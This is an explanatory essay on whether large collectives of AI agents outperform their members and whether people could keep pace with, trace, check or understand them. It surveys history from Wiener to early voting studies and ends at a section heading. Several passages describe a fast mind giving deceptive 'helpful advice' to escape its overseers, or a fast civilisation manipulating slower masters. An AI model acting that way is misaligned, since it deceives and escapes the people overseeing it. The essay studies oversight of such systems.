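# Collective intelligence of many advanced AI systems, and whether people could follow it

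## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge better than its members could alone. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter in a group is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. Later writers found collective intelligence in ant colonies, markets and projects such as Wikipedia. Researchers now ask whether groups of AI systems have it too, and how far it could go, because a company can copy an AI system thousands of times and the copies can exchange messages far faster than people talk.

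*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes swarms of AI systems that could solve problems "at speed and scale unattainable by human groups" and simulate events as complicated as an international conflict. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, treats the coordination of many systems as one of four routes to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly all domains. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a sceptical blog post, sets out the usual argument by analogy: humanity solves problems that no single person could, so a large society of AI systems should do the same.

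Statements like these combine three separate claims. The first is that many AI systems working together would be far more capable than any one of them. The second is that people could not follow what such a group does. The third is that the speed and number of the systems would bring fast change in the real world, for example in medicine or industry.

Each can hold without the others. Suppose a thousand AI systems translate a library in a day, one book each, with a shared glossary. No single system could do this in the time, yet any bilingual reader could compare a page with the original. MoltBook, a social media site for AI systems, is the opposite case. It has over two million participants, too many for anyone to follow, but it is not very capable. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted hard exam questions there for *Superminds Test*, the participants answered almost none of them correctly.

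Progress can be fast or slow whether or not a group of AI systems outperforms its best member, and whether or not people can understand how the group works. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At those prices, today's kind of AI could change many jobs even if no group of AI systems ever outperformed its best member. A group could also out-think the scientists in every laboratory on Earth, in ways nobody understood, and still have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. Genewein and colleagues raise the same difficulty for AI research, which they say is no "armchair science" because it depends on training runs and experiments.

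### Agents, instances and collectives

These systems are mostly language models, programs that read and write text. They process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the number of tokens roughly measures how much computing a task takes. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code or web search. For example, an agent given a bug report opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

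An instance is one running copy of a model, and thousands of instances of the same model can run at once. Human organisations cannot copy their members in this way. Copying an instance preserves its memory as well as its program, so an instance that has spent a week learning a large piece of software can become a hundred instances that all know the software equally well.

A collective is a set of agents that exchange information or divide work. A thousand AI instances answering unconnected customers are not a collective, because none would act differently if the others stopped. Many collectives have an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

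Whether a collective counts as a single agent with aims of its own is a separate question. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a behavioural test, under which a group is a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Their example is a common type of learning program with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic adjusts its ratings to make them more accurate. Neither part aims at the reward, but the pair behaves like one agent that does. The worry for safety is that agents might combine by accident into something with goals that none of them has, and the two-part program shows that they need not be very capable for this to happen.

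### Where an advantage could come from

A collective might outperform a person, or a single agent, because its members think faster, because there are more of them, or because they divide the work better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in 2014 between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. People who discuss "swarms" often don't say which of these advantages they mean, though each has different limits.

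Suppose a task would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours consist of steps that must be done in order, such as running an experiment before interpreting it. Extra agents cannot shorten this serial time. An agent that thinks twice as fast would finish the whole task in 50 hours. Ten agents at the original speed would need 19 hours: 9 for the 90 hours of work they can share, and 10 for the serial steps. A thousand agents would need slightly more than 10 hours, and a million would hardly be faster. Real groups also lose time to coordination, which this example leaves out. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats the limit on parallel work as a central uncertainty for forecasts in which the number of automated researchers grows extremely quickly.

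That number could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would provide enough compute to run more instances for each one running today than there are people alive. They do not predict that the trend will last, and more advanced models may need much more computing per instance. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that so many instances would add much intelligence anyway. Naam reads the experiments as showing that extra agents mainly help to solve many problems sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly.

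Besides saving time, running several agents, each with its own portion of the text, can make use of more tokens than one agent could. This is because a model can take in only so much text at once and handles long texts less reliably than short ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, in which several agents search for information in parallel. The system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

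Better division of work is harder to define precisely. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, separates planners, which break up the task and never write code, from workers, which write code and never plan. This keeps low-level detail from distracting the planners from the larger goal and lets each worker concentrate on one narrow piece. Cursor thinks single agents drift on long tasks because they have to do both jobs. Cursor is explaining its own product, but the explanation is plausible. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI collectives might also need fewer layers of management than human organisations, since an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

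They are more cautious about what collectives do now. Specialisation among agents is often superficial, they write, with one general-purpose model playing several roles under different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work. They consider it an open question how far copies of one model can provide the benefit that human groups get from members who know different things and think differently.

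### What a collective has to beat

Li and colleagues use a deliberately minimal definition of collective intelligence. Let fᵢ(x) be the result that agent i achieves alone on problem x, and let g be the result of the whole group of n agents, which depends on what the members can do and on the way they interact, I. The group shows collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

or, in words, when the group does better than its best member would have done alone. Li and colleagues add that nobody should have fixed a hierarchy or protocol beforehand, because they wanted to know whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously. The inequality itself applies just as well to a group with an orchestrator.

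MoltBook failed this test badly. The researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Overall, the discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that the site's agents commonly ran on, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they worked alone. The discussions scored so low mainly because 98.4% of the posts drew no comment. On the 35 questions that drew comments, the discussions got 8.6% right, still below the single models' 14.3% and 20.0%, though 35 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

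An easier test pointed to the same cause. The researchers split the facts needed to solve a school arithmetic problem across several comments, so an agent had to read them all to find the answer. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply, but when agents attempted a solution, they were right 11 times out of 12. Because the agents mostly ignored one another, the result is strong evidence against the idea that having many agents is enough for collective intelligence, but weak evidence about groups set up to cooperate.

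Beating the best member is also a fairly weak test. Suppose one agent can solve the first 60 of 100 problems and another the last 60. If a checking program always picks the correct answer, the pair scores 100, although neither agent has learned anything from the other. The pair has also used twice as much computing as either agent alone, so perhaps one agent with twice the tokens would have done as well.

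Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to make that comparison standard. Their measure, the collaboration gain, is a ratio:

Γ = performance of the collective ÷ best performance of one agent with the same total budget

A value above 1 means that working together added something beyond the extra resources. Suppose a collective solves 60 problems out of 100 and one agent solves 40 with a quarter of the tokens, so the collective looks 50% better. If the single agent solves 50 with the full budget, the collaboration gain is only 1.2. If it solves 60, the gain is 1 and the teamwork added nothing to the score.

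If the single agent used its budget poorly, the collective would look better than it is. Fan and colleagues require the single agent to use the best strategy that involves no collaboration, and they let the unit of budget vary with the task, from tokens to tool calls. A collective with a gain of 1 can still have a practical advantage if it matches the single agent's score in an hour instead of a week, so the time taken should be reported alongside the ratio.

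The most demanding comparison is with a large human organisation. Genewein and colleagues call a system a "superintelligence" only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This must hold for virtually all tasks, and the system may consist of millions of instances. The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010, because experts with later tools might build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

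*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that "human scale" has no clear meaning because human intelligence is already collective. Fixing the size of the group, its time and its tools partly answers this objection, but nobody can run the experiment. The nearest substitute is a problem that a research field has failed to solve over decades, like the fluid-flow problem that OpenAI gave to about 10,000 agents in 2026. Success on such a problem is strong evidence about problems of that kind, but far too little to establish a claim about "virtually all tasks".

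### Four senses of following

When people say that nobody could follow a large AI collective, they may mean any of four things: that nobody could keep pace with it, trace what it did afterwards, check its results, or understand how it works. An ordinary flight illustrates all four. Air traffic controllers keep pace with the plane by knowing where it is early enough to change its course. If something goes wrong, investigators trace what happened from the flight recorder and the radio log. A passenger who walks out into the right city has checked that the plane arrived, without needing to know any aerodynamics. An engineer understands how the plane flies if they can explain why the wings hold it up and use the same ideas to design another.

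Keeping pace with an AI collective means knowing what its agents are doing in time to intervene. Tracing means using records to reconstruct afterwards how the agents reached a result or came to act as they did. Checking means establishing that a result is correct, with or without knowing why. Understanding means knowing why the result is correct well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere.

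Speed and volume mostly affect whether people can keep pace. If a thousand instances each write 50 tokens a second, they produce about 37,500 words a second, and it would take over 9,000 people, each reading four words a second, to read them all. But controllers do not watch every valve in an aircraft, and a supervisor may not need to read every word. Genewein and colleagues list an open research problem: how people can steer very large groups of agents that work at "vastly superhuman speed" and produce more than anyone could read in full. They open their report by encouraging human readers to ask an AI assistant for a summary. A supervisor could do the same with a collective's output, but would then depend on the summary being accurate.

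Tracing can be done after the agents have finished, so it depends more on complete records than on speed. Checking depends on the kind of result. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language, even if no mathematician has yet understood the proof. Advice on how to run a city has no such test. People may fail to understand even short output that arrives slowly, if its ideas are hard enough. AI systems can also fail to understand what they do collectively. Genewein and colleagues describe markets of agents whose overall behaviour might exceed the comprehension of every participant, much as no trader understands the whole of a financial market.

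## 1959 to 2019: Predictions and early cases of machines too fast to follow

The worry that machines might act too fast for the people in charge of them to follow is older than the idea of superintelligence. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described it in a lecture in December 1959. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that people can perhaps understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but that they may do so only long after the machine has finished its task. His main example was a checkers program that reviewed past games, changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the person who had programmed it.

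In Wiener's example, an automated factory makes as many bottles as it can and bankrupts its owner, who learns in July that it should have stopped in January. The machine does not have to be cleverer than its owner for this to happen. An accountant could easily trace what went wrong, but the owner failed to keep pace with the factory, and an off switch is little help to an owner who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand up.

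I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered groups of machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected intelligent machines to exchange messages so quickly that they could act as one, while human committees are limited to "the slow medium of speech". He thought the machines would probably form a hierarchy. If they communicated closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". People would not need to design the method of communication, because the machines would suggest it themselves.

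Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also thought that an artificial brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can grow too large. He observed that we tend to say a machine has made a "judgement" when it has made a decision whose logic its designers do not fully understand.

### The intelligence explosion and minds that run faster

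*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its best-known form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

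This argument has two gaps. First, Good compares the machine with individuals, but large teams design real computers. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still take longer than a chip company to design its successor, unless someone could run many copies of it. Second, improvements may get harder to find. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of redesigns fit into two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each takes 10% longer than the last, the machines keep improving without an explosion. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern, though he thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

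Good expected the machine to rely on parallel processing as well as speed. Electronic parts would switch perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but the brain does so much at once that a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to match it. He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and a machine made of reliable parts might need fewer operations.

Good thought his theory of how groups of neurons work together would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine. Machines would design the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is demanding, because people who do not understand a machine cannot easily tell whether its advice about controlling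 it is honest.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a humanlike mind locked in a house, with masters who think a million times more slowly. The mind would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of its masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of its own time, or a couple of minutes of theirs, it would find some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

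Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" and thought it much less important than "strong superhumanity", in which the thoughts are beyond us. A dog that thought very fast would probably not produce one human insight, even after a thousand years of thinking. Someone with enough time could work through the records of a fast but humanlike mind and understand each step, because each step is a thought that a person might have had, but more time would not help them understand thoughts that no person could have.

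In his paper, Vinge lists large computer networks, together with their users, as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. He also writes that strongly superhuman minds could exchange far more than words and could copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make them hard to count. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### A fast civilisation studying a slow world

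Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) reverses the usual roles by making humanity the fast mind. In the story, the average IQ is 140 and scientists of Einstein's ability are a thousand times more common than in our world. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit of information. After about seven weeks humanity has 4,194,304 bits, and the flickering stops for ten years.

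Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and that the grid may be a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. To avoid fooling themselves, they show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. The second grid fits the five-dimensional theory and rules out the main rival. By the fifth grid, the scientists' predictions are almost exact. The senders turn out to be rather unintelligent creatures running our universe as a simulation. People learn the creatures' psychology, persuade them to give humans access to their internet, design molecular machines and convince someone to mix the vials that start building them. The contact lasts about three days for the creatures and half a billion years for humanity.

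That is a speed ratio of about 60 billion to one, about 60,000 times Vinge's. The story also gives the fast side more minds and better ones, so it cannot show how much any one of these advantages would do alone. The fast civilisation still needs physical evidence. It learns more from the creatures' experiments than the creatures did, but they had to do the experiments first, and its final plan has to wait for a laboratory and a person with some vials. Yudkowsky's main point is that thinking between observations lets the civilisation get far more out of each one.

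Outside the story he puts the point more boldly, saying that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. The blogger titotal wrote a reply to this passage, which is hard to accept as a claim about what the superintelligence could know. At 30 frames a second, the apple has fallen about two centimetres by the third frame. Over that distance, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by less than the width of an atom, which no webcam can record, and Newton's theory is much simpler to write down. A powerful enough mind might well list Einstein's theory among the possibilities, but it would need other data to learn that the theory was true.

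### Speed, number and quality

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) organised these ideas more systematically by distinguishing three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system, including today's organisations. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

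*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom describes a computer emulation of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap before the cup landed. An emulation running at a million times human speed would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

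The arithmetic holds only for work that consists of thinking. If the thesis depends on growing cells for six weeks, the emulation must wait more than a thousand years of its own time. Bostrom suggests that fast minds might partly cope with the slowness of the physical world by living in virtual worlds or by being very small.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the three forms of superintelligence, concludes that a fast mind should be able to do whatever a comparable collective can, because it doesn't have to divide the task or spend effort communicating. Groups benefit from members who know different things, but the guide argues that one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

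Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could create the others, so they could all eventually do the same things. Even so, people would mainly be unable to keep up with a system's speed or numbers, but they would be unable to understand thinking of a higher quality than their own.

Real organisations can also be slower than their members. The guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react at once, but the company cannot think about the theft in time. It did its thinking in the months or years before, when it wrote its procedures and hired a guard.

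In the discussion under the guide, a reader, Phil Goetz, argued that science has the same trouble. Using four lists of important advances, he found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by about the same factor, and Goetz assumed that the number of scientists did too. He concluded that the total number of recognised advances hardly depends on how many people do science, because a field can only pay attention to so many results. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, blamed the growing difficulty of the problems instead. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and its discoverers won a Nobel prize for fairly simple experiments. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several spotless sheets and placing wires on them with great precision.

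Goetz's figures don't show which of these explanations is right, and his counts may partly reflect how historians choose what to list. If attention is the bottleneck, a collective of AI agents that can read every result might avoid it, but if the remaining problems are harder, extra agents would run into the same difficulty as extra scientists.

### Societies and services in place of a single mind

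While Good, Vinge and Bostrom mostly wrote about one system overtaking humanity, the economist Robin Hanson pictured a whole economy of "ems", emulations of particular human brains, in *The Age of Em* (2016). A company could train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson expected nearly the entire workforce to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen mainly for their productivity. According to the book's summary, ems would often copy whole teams together, and most copies would exist only for a short task.

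Hanson derived the ems' speed from economics. He guessed that their economy would double about once a month, and that the skills a job requires would change about as fast. An em would like a career of perhaps a century before its skills go out of date. Hanson explained on the podcast Future Thinkers that to fit that century into a month, an em has to run at roughly 1,000 times human speed, which means it lives through nearly three years in a day.

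The speed estimate is only as reliable as the guess about growth behind it. Hanson based that guess partly on history, since the economy grew much faster in each era, from foraging to farming to industry, than in the one before. A review at Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacked extraordinary evidence for it. Three eras are indeed very little evidence for predicting a fourth.

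In Hanson's world, people live comfortably on the margins of a society they cannot keep up with. Anyone who checked the news each morning would find that years had passed for the ems. But ems think like people, so a patient historian could make sense of what they had done. In a 2010 paper on emulations, Carl Shulman described a version closer to a single mind. If an em's owners tested its loyalties thoroughly before copying it, and the copies agreed to be deleted before their values could drift apart, any number of them could cooperate as one "superorganism" without needing laws.

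Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI had to resemble a mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that earlier studies had borrowed the picture of a rational agent from models of human decision-making. He started instead from the work AI companies do, developing systems that perform tasks. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Together, such services could cover every task that people want done, including developing new AI services. Progress could then speed up enormously without any single system that improves itself or has plans for the world.

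Services with limited tasks ought to be easier to check. A translation or a circuit design has a specification, and a second system can check the first one's output. Drexler thought that even superintelligent systems could safely check one another if they had different training, different information and no shared goal. A common objection is that customers will pay for systems that handle a whole project, so companies will join the services into something much like an agent. People might also find many services no easier to keep up with than one mind. A thousand narrow services that pass work to each other could redesign a product many times in a night, and the people who specified each service might not know what the whole chain was doing.

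### Living on other people's science

Most of these authors asked whether people could keep control. Ted Chiang asked what would be left for scientists to do in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a very short story published in *Nature* in June 2000 and written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, genetic modification has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than ordinary people and exchange their findings in a form that nobody else can take in. Human journals have received no original research for 25 years and publish second-hand accounts instead. Some scientists have given up. Others practise "hermeneutics", the interpretation of texts, and take apart metahuman devices to work out what the metahumans have discovered.

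The humans in the story are not worse off materially, since they benefit from metahuman inventions, and they can check that a device does what it should. But they can no longer explain why it works or build on the idea themselves, so they have also lost the chance to decide what science should look into next. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on a physics blog, describes the situation as oddly familiar, because scientists already spend much of their time interpreting other scientists' work. The resemblance is real, but unlike Chiang's humans, a physicist stuck on a colleague's paper can usually write to the author and expect an answer that another physicist can understand.

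### The proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians had argued over a milder form of this loss since the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and takes the smallest of them. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that one can replace a map containing it with a smaller map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that into a four-colouring of the original. The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four, so no such map exists.

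Checking that the arrangements were reducible took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and no one could repeat it by hand. Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it is right. No mathematician had done this for the four-color proof. People believed it because they trusted the computer, and Tymoczko thought this made it more like an experiment than a traditional proof.

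Tymoczko illustrated the point with a tale about mathematicians on Mars. A genius named Simon proves many theorems in the normal way, then begins to justify steps that nobody else can follow by saying "Simon says". The others accept them because Simon has always been right. Tymoczko saw no logical difference between "Simon says" and "the computer says", though he allowed that we have better grounds for trusting computers.

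Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check proofs, not what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations that they took on trust. Both replies seem right, though limited, and later work on the theorem supports them. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which others could check with their own programs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in a formal language, and a proof-checking program verified every step.

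Checking the proof was therefore hard for a time, but it is now about as secure as it can be. Understanding has improved much less. Mathematicians can explain the strategy well, and much of it goes back to a failed proof of 1879. But their best answer to why all 633 arrangements are reducible is still that someone tried each one and it worked. Many mathematicians would like a proof that explains why, but nobody has found one yet.

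### Simulations that nobody can inspect step by step

Computer simulations raise a similar difficulty in everyday science. A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and repeatedly calculates how the air in each box affects its neighbours. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know every step that matters to whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for anyone to know all those steps.

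Large simulations almost certainly fit the second definition because of their scale. In 2008, the fastest computers reached a million billion calculations a second. A person checking one calculation a second would need over 100 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe, to go through one hour of such a machine's work.

But scientists can follow a simulation without tracing every step. They wrote down the equations and know what they represent. They can also stop the program, look at any box and rerun the simulation, so they can often trace a single surprising result. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss doubted for such reasons that simulation raises many new problems for philosophy. How well scientists can check the final result depends on the subject. They can compare today's forecast with tomorrow's weather, but they cannot check a projection for 2100 in time to be useful, so confidence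 in it depends on how well the model reproduces the past and how well people understand the physics. Humphreys had a stronger case where a simulation produces a pattern that its makers did not expect and cannot derive from the equations in any shorter way, because they may then know every rule and still be unable to say why the pattern appears.

### Markets that move faster than people react

Automated trading is the clearest early case of people failing to keep pace, and it involved many interacting machines. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

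Investigators from the two American market regulators found that high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to pass them rapidly back and forth. That raised the volume of trading, which made the selling program sell faster. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price began to recover. The prices of individual shares remained chaotic for some minutes, with a few shares selling for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index had fallen by almost 1,000 points, but it regained most of that before the day's trading ended.

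No one could have understood the feedback between the programs in time to act on it. The five-second pause worked because people had decided in advance when a machine should impose one, much like Target's arrangements for theft. Tracing the events went better because the exchanges kept detailed records, but regulators took almost five months to publish their account, and people argued about the causes well after that. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

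Smaller events of this kind were common. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for very fast swings. They counted a crash when a price moved down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds, and they counted upward spikes in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. Their benchmark for human reactions was the time a chess grandmaster takes to notice that the king is in danger, about 0.65 seconds. The statistics of the swings changed at around that duration, which they took as a sign that only machines were trading during shorter swings.

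The count is good evidence that prices often moved too fast for anyone to respond, but weaker evidence of an "ecology" of machines reacting to one another. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon studied similar small crashes and attributed most of them to a type of order that lets one trader buy or sell on several exchanges at once. A single large order of this type can use up all the nearby offers and push the price down ten steps without any other program responding. Most of the swings reversed quickly and did little lasting harm.

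### Does anyone understand a laboratory or a company?

One might object that none of this is special to machines, since no individual understands a modern laboratory, a large company or a market, and people manage well enough. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point about science in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a physics paper whose 99 authors reported an experiment that none of them could have carried out alone. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by trusting others who have parts of it, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

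Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) goes further in arguing that an organisation can have views that differ from those of its members. Suppose a three-member hospital committee will approve a drug only if it is both effective and safe, and the members judge as follows.

| Member | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | no | no |
| Second | no | yes | no |
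| Third | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

On a three-member committee, two members may think a drug is effective and two may think it is safe, while two would vote against approving it. If the committee wants its decisions to follow from its reasons, it must approve the drug anyway. Asking each member about the drug would then give the wrong idea of what the committee thinks. List and Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. Google DeepMind researchers took up the question of group agency for AI systems in 2026.

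The objection succeeds against a careless version of the worry, in which following a collective requires one person to have all of it in mind. By that standard, people would have stopped following science at least a century ago. But Hardwig's physicists have resources that someone watching a large group of machines may lack. Each part of the experiment is understood by someone, and anyone who doubts a number can ask that person, get an answer at the speed of conversation, and ask again if it makes no sense. The person answering also has a reputation to lose. In the hospital, the minutes and votes will show how the committee came to approve a drug that most of its members opposed.

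Markets meet these conditions less well than laboratories. Trading firms understand their own programs but keep them secret, and in May 2010 they had no time to question one another, so regulators had to rely on automatic pauses at the time and on records afterwards. A collective of AI agents could meet the conditions better than a market, because its owner can keep every message and ask any agent to explain itself. It could also meet them less well than a laboratory, because an agent's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer, and there may be no person who understands that agent's part well enough to notice.

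## 2023 and 2024: The first groups of language-model agents

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could run several copies of a capable language model and let them read one another's answers. Over the next two years they tried four main arrangements: agents answered separately and a program took a vote, agents debated, each agent played a role such as programmer or tester, or one agent directed the rest. The arrangements differ in what the agents pass to one another, which largely determines how one agent's mistake can reach the final answer.

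### Independent attempts and a vote

In the simplest arrangement, a program sends the same question to a model many times and returns the most common answer. The answers vary because the model's output is partly random, and the separate runs, or agents, exchange no information.

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 explains why this can work. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) has a probability p of being right, whatever the others do. The probability that the majority is right is

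P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, this is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%.

Now add two more voters. They can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the two sides. If the right answer was one vote behind, two right votes rescue it, and if it was one vote ahead, two wrong votes defeat it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

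P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, k) × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ⁺¹ × (2p − 1), where k = (n − 1)/2

Only the last factor can be negative, so each extra pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half and less likely if p is below. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

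These figures assume that the agents make errors independently. If 101 agents all misread the same third of the questions and are each right 90% of the time on the rest, each agent still scores 60%, but adding more agents cannot raise the majority's score above about 67%. Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share many misreadings. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much shared errors reduce a group's effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence.

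In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took up to 40 answers to each question and chose the final one by vote. Accuracy generally rose with the number of agents, without any elaborate method of cooperation. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the small model Llama2-13B went from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 73% to 85%, close to GPT-4's 88%.

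Generating forty answers, however, takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one, and the researchers did not test a single agent that used the same amount of computation in some other way. When they made a calculation harder by using larger numbers, the benefit of voting first grew and then shrank, presumably because the model no longer produced the right answer often enough for it to win the vote.

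A month later, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that extra votes can lower accuracy. On some multiple-choice tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose with the number of votes and then fell. They call a question easy if the model's most common answer is right and hard if it is wrong. More votes push accuracy towards 100% on easy questions and towards zero on hard ones.

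Suppose a model takes a test with two possible answers to each question. It gets the 60 easy questions right 80% of the time and the 40 hard ones right 40% of the time. If it answers each question once, it scores 64 on average. Taking the majority of seven answers per question raises the average score to almost 70, but taking the majority of 101 lowers it to 61, because the majority is then wrong on nearly every hard question.

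Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, a 2026 study of agents that use websites, going from 1 to 20 votes on each action cut the success rate on one test from 22.6% to 15.1%. This probably happened because agents described the same action in different words, which split the vote.

### Debate over several rounds

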